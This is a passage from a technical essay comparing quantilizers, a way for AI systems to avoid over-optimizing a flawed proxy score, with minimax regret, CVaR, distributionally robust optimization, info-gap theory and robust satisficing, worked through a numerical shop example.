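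Experimenters can also give subjects a hedge by accident. They often ask several questions and pay for one picked at random, which works like a coin toss between the answers. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon and colleagues, 2022) found that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects treated the questions as a single combined problem, while the other half treated each one separately.

Even if the system sticks to its random draw, maximin over averages gives no extra weight to the 1% chance of losing 980 points, a loss some businesses would not survive.

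### Minimax regret

In 1954, Savage suggested the minimax-regret rule as another way to deal with unknown probabilities. A rule's regret in a given state is the gap between the best true value available in that state and the true value the rule achieves. The minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest regret across states.

In the shop, this rule has to balance two bad cases. The 100-point plan might be genuine, with the hidden cost on some other plan that the rule often takes. Or the 100-point plan might carry the whole cost, leaving a 30-point plan as the best choice. Let t be the probability of taking the 100-point plan and s the probability of taking each of the other 99 plans in the top tenth. Both cases give the same regret when

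100 + 1,000s = 30 + 1,000t, or t = s + 0.07.

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, s is 0.93% and t is 7.93%. Including any of the 10-point plans would raise the largest regret.

| Rule | Chance of the 100-point plan | Guaranteed value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 7.9% | −52.1 | 82.1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 11.7 | 88.3 |
| Copying γ | 0.1% | 5.2 | 94.8 |
| Maximizer | 100% | −900 | 930 |

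The minimax-regret rule takes the faulty plan about eight times as often as the quantilizer does. It gives up almost 64 points of guaranteed value to reduce the largest regret by about 6. It does so because missing the 100 points counts as a loss in the states where they are real, so an inflated score makes the faulty plan more attractive. If the counting fault gave that plan 1,000 points instead of 100, the minimax-regret rule would take it 97% of the time, compared with 10% for the best quantilizer. Minimax regret therefore seems a poor choice when the main worry is a fault in the score.

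### Quantile maximization

*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) describes people who judge each action by one quantile of its possible outcomes, such as the median, and take the action for which that quantile is highest. Despite its similar name, this rule works quite differently from quantilization. It takes quantiles over the outcomes of each action, needs no base distribution, and usually picks a single action.

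Suppose the shop's owner thinks the hidden cost of 1,000 is equally likely to be on any of the 1,000 plans. The 100-point plan then has a 99.9% chance of being worth 100 and a 0.1% chance of being worth −900. Its median value is 100, so an owner who maximizes the median takes it. An owner who maximizes the 1st percentile takes it too, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. An advantage of quantile maximization is that rare extreme outcomes don't distort the choice, but a quantilizer is meant to guard against rare extreme harms.

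### Is maximin too cautious?

Judging each action by its worst possible outcome is the extreme case of quantile maximization. Rostek repeats the common complaint that people who did this "would not invest, would not drive, and so on". The worst possible outcome of any car journey, for example, is a fatal crash.

The complaint is much weaker against Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which is based on the worst plausible probabilities rather than the worst outcome. A driver who thinks the chance of a fatal crash is between one in ten million and one in a million can still decide the journey is worthwhile. The quantilizer has a similar protection, because the budget limits how much harm the opponent can do on average.

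In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. In the shop's best case, the chosen plans have no hidden cost, so Hurwicz's rule is the same as multiplying the budget by α. With equal weights, the budget falls from 1 to 0.5 and the top tenth of the list is still the best slice, so that choice doesn't depend on extreme pessimism. The owner would move to the top 1% only if the worst case had a weight below 17%, and would maximize only if the weight were below 7%.

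Caution can still sacrifice a lot of value when harms are large but evenly spread. Suppose every plan in the shop does 10 points of hidden harm, and the owner knows only that the average is 10. The 20-point plans are really worth 10 points each, and the 100-point plan is worth 90. But the quantilizer's best guarantee falls to zero when the average harm is 6.17, so at 10 a system that followed Taylor's rule would do nothing.

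## Robust optimization and risk measures

Taylor's rule does nothing in that case because a limit on average harm lets the opponent put all the harm on one plan. A different limit would lead to a different rule. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like inventory, schedules and investments, have studied for decades which worst cases a decision should withstand. Some of their results apply to quantilizers almost unchanged.

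### Ordering stock with little information

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces its subject to Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), a study for the RAND Corporation. Scarf considered a seller who has to buy stock before learning the demand, knowing only the mean and variance of its distribution.

Suppose a newsagent buys papers for $1, sells them for $5 and throws away any left over. Demand averages 100 papers a day, with a standard deviation of 20. Ordering 115 papers gives the best worst case, a guaranteed expected profit of $360. In that worst case, demand is 90 papers on four days in five and 140 on the other, so the newsagent sells 95 on average. If demand follows a bell curve instead, the best order is about 117 papers, which earns $372.00 on average, about 12 cents more than ordering 115. If the selling price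 fell below $1.04, the cautious newsagent would order nothing, much as Taylor's agent does nothing when no q gives a positive guaranteed value.

Planners more often use a stochastic program, which picks the decision with the best expected result under a single probability distribution. That distribution is usually an estimate, and a decision may look best because of errors in the estimate. Kuhn and colleagues list different fields' names for this problem, including the optimizer's curse, error maximization and overfitting. The problem is close to the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

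In 1973, Soyster proposed doing without probabilities. Robust optimization, as the approach is now known, looks for the decision that does best when the unknown quantities take their worst values within some set. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) puts the probabilities back but doesn't assume that anyone knows them exactly. It picks the decision x that solves

max over x of [min over P in 𝒫 of E_P(reward of x)].

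The ambiguity set 𝒫 contains every distribution the planner wants to guard against, and the inner minimum is the worst-case expectation. The formula is Gilboa and Schmeidler's, used as a planning tool.

Scarf's ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Such sets include some implausible distributions, such as one in which demand is always either 90 or 140. Since about 2013, researchers have often started from a nominal distribution, typically the empirical distribution of past data, and included every distribution within a certain distance of it.

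Planners can also limit how many things they prepare to have go wrong at once. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) describes such a limit, called a "budget of uncertainty". Suppose a delivery route has 100 uncertain travel times, and a planner makes sure the van will be on time even if any 30 of them, rather than all 100, are as long as they can be. If the errors in the estimated times are independent and symmetric, the van will be late with probability at most e^(−30²/200), or about 1.1%. The shop's owner also has a budget, but has no reason to think that hidden costs are independent, so the same argument doesn't apply.

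Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis also tested how much worse an investor does with robust optimization. They used 300 months of returns on ten assets and looked for portfolios with a good average return and a low chance of losing money. Solving the exact problem for eight target returns took 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions took under ten minutes. On the original data, the exact solutions lowered the chance of a loss by at most 2–3% compared with the two better robust methods. When they randomly changed each return by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the exact solution every time. They report a single random trial but call its results typical.

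### The average of a tail

One of the robust methods in that test was based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen tail of a distribution. Suppose an insurer considers 1,000 equally likely scenarios for the coming year. It pays out nothing in 500 of them, $10 million in 400, $20 million in 90, $30 million in nine and $100 million in one. Its average payout is $6.17 million. Its CVaR at the 10% level is $21.7 million, the average payout over the 100 most expensive scenarios.

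These are the shop's numbers, with payouts in place of proxy scores, and 21.7 is the expected score of the 0.1-quantilizer. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis give a second description of CVaR, its dual form, which explains the match. If scenario i has probability P_i and loss L_i, the CVaR at level α is the largest value of

Σ Q_i L_i, where Σ Q_i = 1 and 0 ≤ Q_i ≤ P_i/α.

The insurer's CVaR is the highest expected payout an imaginary opponent can cause by changing the probabilities of the scenarios without making any of them more than 1/α times as likely as before. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show how to find it by giving the most expensive scenario its maximum probability, then the next most expensive, until the probabilities add up to 1.

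The quantilizer has the same cap, p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, and the same filling procedure, but it reweights its own actions to raise its score. In risk management, the opponent reweights events that the insurer can't control, in order to hurt the insurer. The insurer wants this tail average to be low, while the shop's owner wants it to be high.

Kuhn and colleagues mention an optimistic version of DRO, which assumes the best distribution in the ambiguity set instead of the worst. The quantilizer's expected score is optimistic in this sense. This optimism is reasonable because a system can choose the probabilities of its own actions, whereas it can't choose those of the weather or the stock market. The owner then makes a pessimistic correction by subtracting k/q for hidden costs.

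Robust optimization and quantilization also use their starting distributions differently. An insurer's nominal distribution estimates the true one, so the insurer can shrink the ambiguity set around it as data accumulate. A quantilizer's base distribution γ describes what people do, not how the system ought to act. More records of their behavior would make γ more exact, but the owner would need better evidence about k to justify a different q.

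An agent that manages its risk with CVaR is therefore not a quantilizer, despite the shared formula. CVaR protects against unlucky outcomes when the odds are known, whereas the quantilizer's cap protects an agent that doesn't know where the harm is. Suppose the shop's owner thinks the hidden cost of 1,000 is equally likely to be on any plan, and judges each plan by the average of its worst 1% of outcomes. The 100-point plan has a 0.1% chance of being worth −900 and is otherwise worth 100, so its average is 0, compared with −80 for a 20-point plan. The owner takes the 100-point plan every time.

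CVaR also has a formula with no probabilities to adjust, which for the quantilizer reads

expected score = min over s of [s + E(U − s)⁺/q].

Subtracting k/q gives the guaranteed value, which is the minimum over s of

s + [E(U − s)⁺ − k]/q.

In the shop, with k = 1, the bracketed term is zero at s = 11.7, so the guaranteed value can't exceed 11.7 for any q. It equals 11.7 at q = 0.1. This is another way to derive the stopping level in McCall's model of job search.

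### Where the charge of k/q comes from

Taylor's proof shows that the opponent does the most damage by putting the whole budget where p(a)/γ(a) is largest, so the penalty is k times the maximum of that ratio. The same penalty follows from a general fact about norms.

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, for example by the largest absolute value or the sum of the absolute values. Every norm has a dual norm, which for p is the largest value of Σ p(a)c(a) when c has size 1. If the owner limits the size of c to k, the largest possible expected hidden cost of a rule is k times the dual norm of p. When the norm is the average absolute value under γ, the dual norm of p is the cost multiplier.

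Bertsimas, Pachamanova and Sim (2004), in *Robust Linear Optimization Under General Norms*, worked out the general case, a linear problem with uncertain coefficients. If a norm limits how far the coefficients can be from their estimates, the planner can solve an ordinary problem with a safety margin added, equal to the limit multiplied by the dual norm of the decision, suitably scaled. In the shop, the coefficients are the plans' true values, the estimates are the proxy scores and the decision is a list of probabilities. Their theorem therefore gives the quantilizer's penalty, 11 years before Taylor's paper. Taylor's paper added the idea of measuring harm under a trusted source of actions.

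Statisticians rely on the same duality. They often add a penalty on large coefficients when they fit a line to data, so that the line doesn't follow the noise too closely. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows when such a penalty gives the same answer as guarding against the worst errors in the data.

An owner who is unsure of k can also use the charge to choose q. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting performance against robustness for uncertainty sets of different sizes, instead of fixing the size in advance. In the shop, this means finding how much the expected score rises with each unit added to the cost multiplier.

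| Increase in the cost multiplier | Increase in expected score | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 6.17 to 12.34 | 6.17 |
| 2 to 10 | 12.34 to 21.7 | 1.17 |
| 10 to 100 | 21.7 to 37 | 0.17 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 37 to 100 | 0.07 |

Raising the multiplier is worthwhile if the gain per unit is more than k, the cost per unit. The gain per unit falls steeply after a multiplier of 10, so an owner who knows only that k is between 0.17 and 1.17 still knows enough to choose the top tenth.

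### Other limits on hidden cost

So far the budget has limited the average hidden cost. The owner might instead limit the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared cost and gives large harms extra weight. Or the owner might limit the largest hidden cost of any plan. With each limit set at 1, the shop's rules have these guaranteed values:

| Rule | Average at most 1 | Root mean square at most 1 | Maximum at most 1 |
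|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | −900 | 68.4 | 99 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | −63 | 27 | 36 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 11.7 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Copying γ | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |

The second column of figures reverses the order of the first three rules. Under a root-mean-square budget of k, a quantilizer's charge is k/√q instead of k/q. With k = 1, the charge is about 3.2 for q = 0.1, 10 for q = 0.01 and 31.6 for the maximizer.

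The limits differ in how much hidden cost they allow a single plan to have. An average of 1 allows up to 1,000, a root mean square of 1 allows up to √1,000, or about 31.6, and a maximum of 1 allows only 1. If all 100 points of the top plan are false, its hidden cost is 100, which exceeds both of the stricter limits. In that case, an owner who assumed a root mean square of 1 would maximize and expect at least 68.4 points, but would get none.

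The best guarantee under any of these limits can be found as in the maximin calculation. The opponent lowers every plan that scores above some level t to a true value of t, using the lowest t that the budget allows, and the best rule guarantees t. For an average budget of 1, t is 11.7. With a root-mean-square budget of 1, the opponent can lower the top plan only to 68.4, which is well above every other score, so the maximizer is the best rule.

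A more realistic root-mean-square budget would have to allow for 100 false points on one plan, so the limit must be at least 3.16. At that limit, the maximizer's guarantee falls to zero and the 0.1-quantilizer's is again 11.7. The best rule has a higher guarantee than either. It weights each plan by how far its score exceeds t, with p(a) proportional to γ(a) × (U(a) − t)⁺. In the shop example, t is 16.2 and the rule chooses the faulty plan about 15% of the time.

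The charge for this rule involves the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from γ:

χ² = Σ p(a)²/γ(a) − 1.

The χ² divergence from γ is zero for copying γ, 9 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 999 for the maximizer. By the same duality as before, the worst expected hidden cost is k√(1 + χ²).

A fourth option is to limit an exponential average, so that the average of e^(c/λ) under γ is at most e^(k/λ). Large harms then use up the budget extremely fast. A rule's expected hidden cost is at most k + λ × KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of p(a)/γ(a) over the actions the rule takes. The opponent can reach this bound if errors can go in both directions, because unseen benefits on some actions then free up budget for harm on others.

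| Limit on hidden cost | Worst expected hidden cost | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most k | k × cost multiplier | Quantilizer |
| Root mean square at most k | k√(1 + χ²) | Weight actions by γ(a) × (U(a) − t)⁺ |
| Average of e^(c/λ) at most e^(k/λ), errors in both directions | k + λ × KL | Weight actions by γ(a) × e^(U(a)/λ) |
| Maximum at most k | k | Maximizer |

The KL rule's results depend heavily on λ. With λ = 10 and k = 1, the limit allows the faulty plan's score to be about 47 points too high if there are no errors elsewhere. Most of the score would still be accurate, so the rule chooses the plan 90% of the time and guarantees 31.0. With λ = 30, the limit allows an error of about 107 points, which is enough to cancel the whole score. The rule then chooses the plan only 2% of the time, and its guarantee falls to 6.5.

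Gotoh and colleagues compare ambiguity sets by how quickly the worst-case expectation gets worse as each set begins to grow. With the roles reversed, the same comparison shows what determines the gain in score from a first small departure from γ. Under the quantilizer's cap, the gain depends on the average score minus the lowest, which is 6.17 in the shop. Under a chi-squared limit, it depends on the standard deviation, which is 7.5. If the counting fault gave the top plan 1,000 points instead of 100, the gap between the average and lowest scores would rise only to 7.07, but the standard deviation would rise to 32. A chi-squared limit therefore lets one inflated score strongly influence the system's choice even when it departs only slightly from γ, while a small departure under the quantilizer's cap mostly removes the worst plans.

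The average budget also has the weakest requirements. For harms that are never negative, the average can't exceed the root mean square, which can't exceed the maximum. The 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee of 11.7 therefore holds under all three limits in the first table. The maximizer's 68.4 no longer holds if harm is more concentrated than the owner assumed. This seems a good reason to prefer the quantilizer when nobody knows how large a rare harm could be. If the owner has solid evidence that no single plan can do much damage, such as a contract that caps the shop's losses, the average budget gives up most of the available value.

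### Penalties and imaginary opponents

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, arrived at the same mathematics for different, mostly practical reasons, such as encouraging the system to explore. They often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the system's policy, its way of choosing actions, varied or close to a reference policy.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that the best policy under such a penalty is also the best policy for an altered reward, chosen by an imaginary opponent to make the system do badly. The opponent is penalized for changing the reward, by an amount that depends on the form of the original penalty. The result covers any objective that is concave in how often the system takes each action, meaning that averaging two policies never gives a lower value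 than the average of their values. This includes the quantilizer's objective, which is expected score minus k times the cost multiplier.

Penalties based on entropy or KL divergence grow exponentially with the size of the reward cut. If the opponent lowers an action's reward by x, the penalty is λ(e^(x/λ) − 1) times the action's base probability. With λ = 10, the penalty is about 17 times the base probability for a cut of 10 points and about 220,000 times for a cut of 100 points. Under Taylor's budget, the second cut would use only ten times as much as the first. This is why the KL rule with λ = 10 relies so heavily on the shop's 100-point score.

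Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which altered rewards a given penalty protects against. For any reward in that set, the policy's expected reward is at least its penalized score, which is its original expected reward minus the penalty. They studied the α-divergences, a family of penalties that includes KL divergence at α = 1 and half the chi-squared divergence at α = 2. Across the family, the worst altered reward makes the system indifferent between the actions it uses, as the shop's opponent does.

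These results weaken the argument for quantilizers from Taylor's theorem, which proves that a quantilizer is the best rule against a certain opponent. A commenter on Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* points out that almost any reasonable penalty is optimal against some opponent, and that the useful question is which opponent best represents the problem people want to solve. Another commenter, on *Explained simply: quantilizers*, makes a similar point about best-of-n and KL penalties. The theorem of Husain and colleagues supports both points. The case for quantilizing therefore depends on whether the average budget correctly describes what people know, which Taylor's theorem can't show.

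### When to drop the highest scores

None of the rules in the table drops a plan for scoring too high. They all treat the same amount of hidden cost as equally plausible for a 100-point plan and a 10-point plan with the same base probability. The higher-scoring plan may deserve more doubt, and Gillen's method can account for this because it learns how uncertain each action's value is. As Gillen explained in reply to a commenter, the resulting rule is only sometimes a quantilizer, because in effect it ranks actions by a lower bound on their value instead of by their score. An action with a high score but a very uncertain value can therefore fall below the cutoff.

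In a simplified version for the shop, the owner keeps the budget of 1 but also allows for up to d further points of hidden cost on the faulty 100-point plan, which don't count towards the budget. The owner then ranks that plan as worth 100 − d. The other 99 plans in the top tenth guarantee 10.8 on their own, so the owner should keep the faulty plan only if 100 − d is above 10.8, which means d must be below about 89.

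Dropping the plan makes little difference if only its own score is in doubt. With d = 100, the guarantee is 10.7 with the plan and 10.8 without it, because a 0.1-quantilizer chooses the plan only 1% of the time. If the plan could also do serious damage, so that d is 1,000, keeping it would lower the guarantee to 1.7.

If the owner doubts more of the high scores, the best rule can select the middle slice that Altair asked about. Suppose the owner allows for 100 extra points of hidden cost on the top plan and 25 on each of the 30-point plans. The top plan's lower bound is then 0 and the 30-point plans' is 5, both below those of the 10-point plans. The best rule draws from the 490 plans that score 10 or 20, excludes the ten above them and the 500 below, and guarantees a value of 9.8.

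A second reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* supports cutting off the upper end for tasks such as stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough and most of the danger lies in strange actions at the 99.99th. The cutoff doesn't help with a task like curing cancer, where success would require a strange action.

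## Fixing a target and maximizing robustness

The guarantees so far depend on a limit on hidden harm, and the shop's owner has no good way to find that limit. The owner may find it easier to say how much the shop needs. Suppose the shop can't cover its rent and wages unless its plans have an average true value of at least 15 points. The owner can then work out how large the hidden-cost budget k could become before each rule falls short of 15, and choose the rule that tolerates the largest k. Researchers call this robust satisficing.

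### How wrong can the estimate be?

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for people who have an estimate but don't know how far off it might be. The best information might point to a sea-level rise of 1 cm per decade, for example, without showing how large the error could be. An info-gap model surrounds the estimate with larger and larger sets of possibilities, each containing the one before. The robustness of a decision d is the size α of the largest set in which its result is always acceptable:

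robustness of d = max {α : R(d, u) ≥ R_c for every u in U(α)},

where R(d, u) is the result if the truth is u, R_c is the lowest acceptable result and U(α) is the set of size α. The theory recommends the decision with the greatest robustness.

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) defends fixing a target and maximizing robustness as a standard of rational choice. Its main example is a student choosing between Brown and Swarthmore to study field biology. If Brown has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them and still be satisfactory. The student can see this without estimating the probability that anyone will leave.

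They read Simon's satisficing as a concession to limited minds, since an ideal reasoner with unlimited capacity would still maximize. In their view, robust satisficing is right even for the ideal reasoner, because that reasoner still lacks information about the world. The same reason applies to AI systems, because more computing power does not supply information about what the proxy score leaves out.

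### The largest tolerable budget

We can apply info-gap theory to the shop by treating the proxy scores as the estimate and the budget k as the size of the error. Nobody seems to have published this application, but it takes only a few steps.

A rule with expected score S and cost multiplier M has a guaranteed value of S − kM. It therefore guarantees a target τ for any budget up to

(S − τ)/M.

For a given limit on M, a quantilizer has the highest S, so the most robust rule is a quantilizer. With M = 1/q, its tolerable budget is q(S − τ), which is the sum of γ(a) × (U(a) − τ) over the actions in its slice. An action that scores above τ adds to this sum, and an action that scores below τ reduces it. The best slice therefore contains every action above the target and none below it, and

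largest tolerable budget = E[(U − τ)⁺].

For a target of 15, this is

0.09 × 5 + 0.009 × 15 + 0.001 × 85 = 0.67.

The owner should draw from the 100 plans that score at least 15, so q is 0.1. Drawing from the top 1% guarantees the target only up to a budget of 0.22, and maximizing only up to 0.085. The top half averages 12.34 points, so drawing from it misses the target even with no hidden costs.

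A satisficer with an aspiration level of 15 does the same if it draws its plans from γ. The equation is McCall's stopping condition again, solved for the charge instead of the stopping level. An owner who knew that k was 0.67 and followed Taylor's rule would choose the same slice and get a guaranteed value of exactly 15.

The owner still needs to know whether k is below 0.67. This is easier than estimating k exactly, but rare harms are still difficult to estimate.

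The result also depends on applying the target to an average over random draws. Schwartz and colleagues want a good enough outcome for the student, who attends only one college. If the owner requires the drawn plan to be worth at least 15 points, the most robust choice is the faulty 100-point plan. It can lose 85 points before falling below the target, while a 20-point plan can lose only five. Applying info-gap theory to single plans therefore leads to the same choice as maximizing.

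Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing gets its appeal from probabilities that its defenders claim to do without. In the shop, probability does justify robust satisficing, but the owner doesn't have to settle on any numbers. Whatever probabilities the owner assigns to values of k, the budget is at least as likely to be below 0.67 as below 0.22. The guarantee is therefore most likely to hold for the rule with the largest tolerable budget. Ben-Haim (2010) cites "proxy theorems" that establish a similar link between robustness and probability in other problems, under particular conditions.

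Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should satisfice instead of optimizing with robustness in mind. For the shop, the answer depends on whether falling just short of 15 points is much worse than reaching it. If the shop would close below 15, it makes sense to focus on reaching 15. If 14 points would be nearly as good, a rule based only on whether the guarantee reaches 15 leaves out most of what the owner cares about.

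### Minimizing the loss per unit of error

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, also start from a target, but they don't look for the point at which a decision first misses it. They allow the result to fall below the target by an amount proportional to the error, and make the rate of loss κ as small as possible. In terms of rewards, they choose a decision that solves

minimize κ, subject to: expected reward ≥ τ − κ × error, for every possible error.

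In their work, the error is the distance between the true probability distribution and the distribution of past data. They call the rate of loss a fragility measure. In tests on an investment portfolio and on planning stock across a network, their solutions did better on new data than the usual methods did.

For the shop, the error is again k. The constraint becomes

S − kM ≥ τ − κk, for every k ≥ 0.

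At k = 0, this requires the expected score to reach the target τ. As k grows, the fixed numbers S and τ matter less, so κ must be at least M. The solution is therefore the rule with the lowest cost multiplier among those whose expected score is at least τ. This rule is another quantilizer, with the largest slice whose average score is still τ.

For q between 0.1 and 0.5, the expected score is 10 + 1.17/q. Setting this equal to 15 gives q ≈ 0.234 and a cost multiplier of about 4.3. The system takes one of the top 100 plans about 43% of the time and a 10-point plan otherwise.

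This application to hidden costs also appears to be new but has a close precedent. According to unsigned online notes on *Robust Satisficing*, the portfolio problem reduces to minimizing the largest single holding while meeting a target return and a limit on tail losses. When γ gives every plan equal probability, minimizing the largest probability assigned to any plan is the same as minimizing the cost multiplier.

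The method works only if the worst-case loss grows no faster than the error. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives an example in which it grows faster. A firm chooses where to put a hub, and its cost is the average squared distance to its customers. If a few customers could be arbitrarily far away, no finite κ is large enough. The shop does not have this problem because its worst expected hidden cost is exactly proportional to k.

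### Why the answers differ

For a target of 15, info-gap theory gives q = 0.1 and Long, Sim and Zhou's model gives q = 0.234. The first rule keeps a reserve of 6.7 points above the target, and its guarantee holds until hidden costs use up that reserve. The second keeps no reserve, so any hidden cost can take the result below 15, but the result declines more slowly as hidden costs grow.

*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) shows that the two approaches are the ends of one family. It replaces the permitted loss of κ × error with (κ × error)^r, where r (written p in the paper) is at least 1. Setting r to 1 gives Long, Sim and Zhou's model. As r grows, the permitted loss becomes very small for small errors and very large for large ones. The limit is the info-gap rule.

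In the shop example, every member of the family is a quantilizer. For a target of 15, the best q is 0.234/r until it reaches 0.1 at r = 2.34, and it stays at 0.1 after that. The table gives the guaranteed values for three members of the family.

| Actual budget k | r = 1 (q = 0.234) | r = 2 (q = 0.117) | Info-gap (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20 | 21.7 |
| 0.67 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 15 |
| 1.17 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
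| 3 | 2.2 | −5.6 | −8.3 |

The info-gap rule is the best of the three for budgets below 1.17 and the worst above that. An owner who thinks k is probably small but could be several times larger than expected may prefer the first column.

Saday and colleagues also tested whether a target is easier to work with than an estimate of the error. In one experiment, a program chose insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, based on how much carbohydrate each patient planned to eat. The actual amount differed from the plan with a standard deviation of 32, roughly the carbohydrate in two slices of bread. A standard robust method did best when its designers gave it the right error size, but both robust satisficing methods did better when the designers gave it the wrong one. Saday and colleagues argue that a clinician can choose a target blood-glucose level more easily than an error size.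 This seems right for medicine, where guidelines already set such levels.

In another experiment, on an artificial problem, the errors were sometimes too large for any choice to reach the target reliably. In those cases, all the methods kept missing it, but the version with r = 2 fell short by the least.

Robustness can also mean tolerance of errors in carrying out a decision. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) looks for the acceptable option that can change the most and still be acceptable, such as a cake recipe that still works when the cook measures carelessly. This protects against mistakes in following the recipe, but not against a fault in how judges score the cake.

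### Choosing the target

A more ambitious target leads both methods to choose more selectively.

| Target | Largest tolerable budget | Info-gap slice | Its chance of the faulty plan | Long, Sim and Zhou's slice | Its chance of the faulty plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.67 | Top 50% | 0.2% | Whole list | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.67 | Top 10% | 1% | Top 23.4% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 0.12 | Top 1% | 10% | Top 3.4% | 2.9% |
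| 50 | 0.05 | Top 0.1% | 100% | Top 0.35% | 29% |

With a target of 50, the info-gap rule always takes the faulty plan, because no other plan scores that much. The small tolerable budget is a useful warning. If all 100 points of that plan are false, they alone bring the average hidden cost to 0.1, twice the tolerable budget. But the owner has to act on the warning by lowering the target, since the method will still return a most robust rule. Ben-Haim regards how much robustness is enough as a value judgment.

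The owner can at least see how much robustness a lower target would add. Lowering the target by one point raises the largest tolerable budget by q, so going from 15 to 14 raises it by 0.1, to 0.77. The gain from a lower target isn't always known. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), the first statistical guarantee, published in 2024, for Long, Sim and Zhou's approach gets weaker as the target becomes more lenient, with no provable gain in robustness.

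*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) goes further by limiting the probability that a decision will fall short of the target, using past cases to estimate how far off predictions tend to be. For the shop, the method has the same weakness as Gillen's bounds, since a sample of checked plans can easily miss a rare, costly one.

### Maximin in disguise?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued for years that info-gap theory only restates Wald's maximin rule. In *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011), he proves that the info-gap formula is "a Maximin model in disguise". The proof treats the size of the error as part of the decision. In the shop, the owner chooses a rule and a budget k together, and an opponent then chooses hidden costs within that budget. The owner's payoff is k if the rule still achieves 15, and minus infinity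 if it doesn't. The highest payoff the owner can guarantee is 0.67, the same answer as before.

Ben-Haim had replied to this charge in April 2010, in a set of answers to common questions. He argued that robust satisficing and maximin are different methods because they sometimes lead to different choices. Suppose the owner estimates that k is 2 and needs 12 points. At k = 2, the top half of the list guarantees 8.3 points and the top tenth only 1.7, so maximin prefers the top half. But the top tenth guarantees 12 points for k up to 0.97, and the top half only for k up to 0.17, so robust satisficing prefers the top tenth, even though the owner doesn't expect either guarantee of 12 points to hold.

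Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as using maximin, by assuming the satisficer believes in a suitable size of error. For example, an observer could explain the choice of the top tenth by assuming the owner thinks k is 0.97. But the owner thinks k is 2, and Ben-Haim points out that people can't change their beliefs just to make the worst case acceptable.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different things. Sniedovich's theorem allows any payoff, including the size of the error itself, so he is right that info-gap theory needs no new mathematics. Ben-Haim compares info-gap theory with maximizing the worst result for a fixed size of error, and he is right that someone who starts from a required result may choose differently from someone who starts from an estimated error. That choice may not be wise. The owner in the example gives up 6.6 points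 of guaranteed value, which makes sense only if the estimate of 2 is very unreliable or if anything below 12 is equally bad.

Sniedovich's *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) also objects that the method has a "local orientation", because it works outward from an estimate that may be badly wrong. Ben-Haim answers that the sets usually grow without limit. That is true, but the robustness of a decision depends only on where it first fails. In the shop, the info-gap rule for a target of 15 ignores what happens when k exceeds 0.67. If k is 5, that rule guarantees −28.3, while the top half of the list guarantees 2.3.

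Kurtz and van Parys revived the dispute in March 2026, this time over Long, Sim and Zhou's model. They proved that, under common convexity conditions, at least one of the model's best solutions is also the best worst-case solution for some size of error. They call such models "robust formulations in disguise", apparently unaware that Sniedovich had said something very similar. Their theorem assumes that possible errors are limited, which isn't true in the shop example, but its conclusion still holds there because the 0.234-quantilizer is a best rule for k = 1.17.

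With k = 1.17, every quantilizer with q between 0.1 and 0.5 guarantees 10 points, so the budget alone doesn't determine which one to choose. The target does, because only one of these quantilizers averages 15 points if there are no hidden costs.

Kurtz and van Parys propose a replacement for situations in which nobody knows the size of the error. For each size in some range, they compare a decision's worst case with the best worst case achievable by someone who knew that size. They then choose the decision whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the shop, with k anywhere from 0 to 1, this gives a quantilizer with a cost multiplier of 88.3. It falls 65 points short at both ends of the range, takes the faulty plan about 9% of the time and has a guaranteed value of −53.3 when k is 1. The method has the same weakness as minimax regret, because the range includes a k of 0, at which the 100 points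 are real. The user can make it more cautious by allowing larger shortfalls for some sizes of error than for others, but would have to decide how much the 100-point score should count.

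## Decisions repeated over time

The guarantees so far cover a single choice, but the shop needs a new plan every season. If its system acts as a 0.1-quantilizer each time, any one plan is at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution γ. But a given pair of plans over two seasons can be up to 100 times as likely, and a given sequence of ten plans up to ten billion times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from a combination of plans rather than from any one of them.

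### How the cost multiplier compounds

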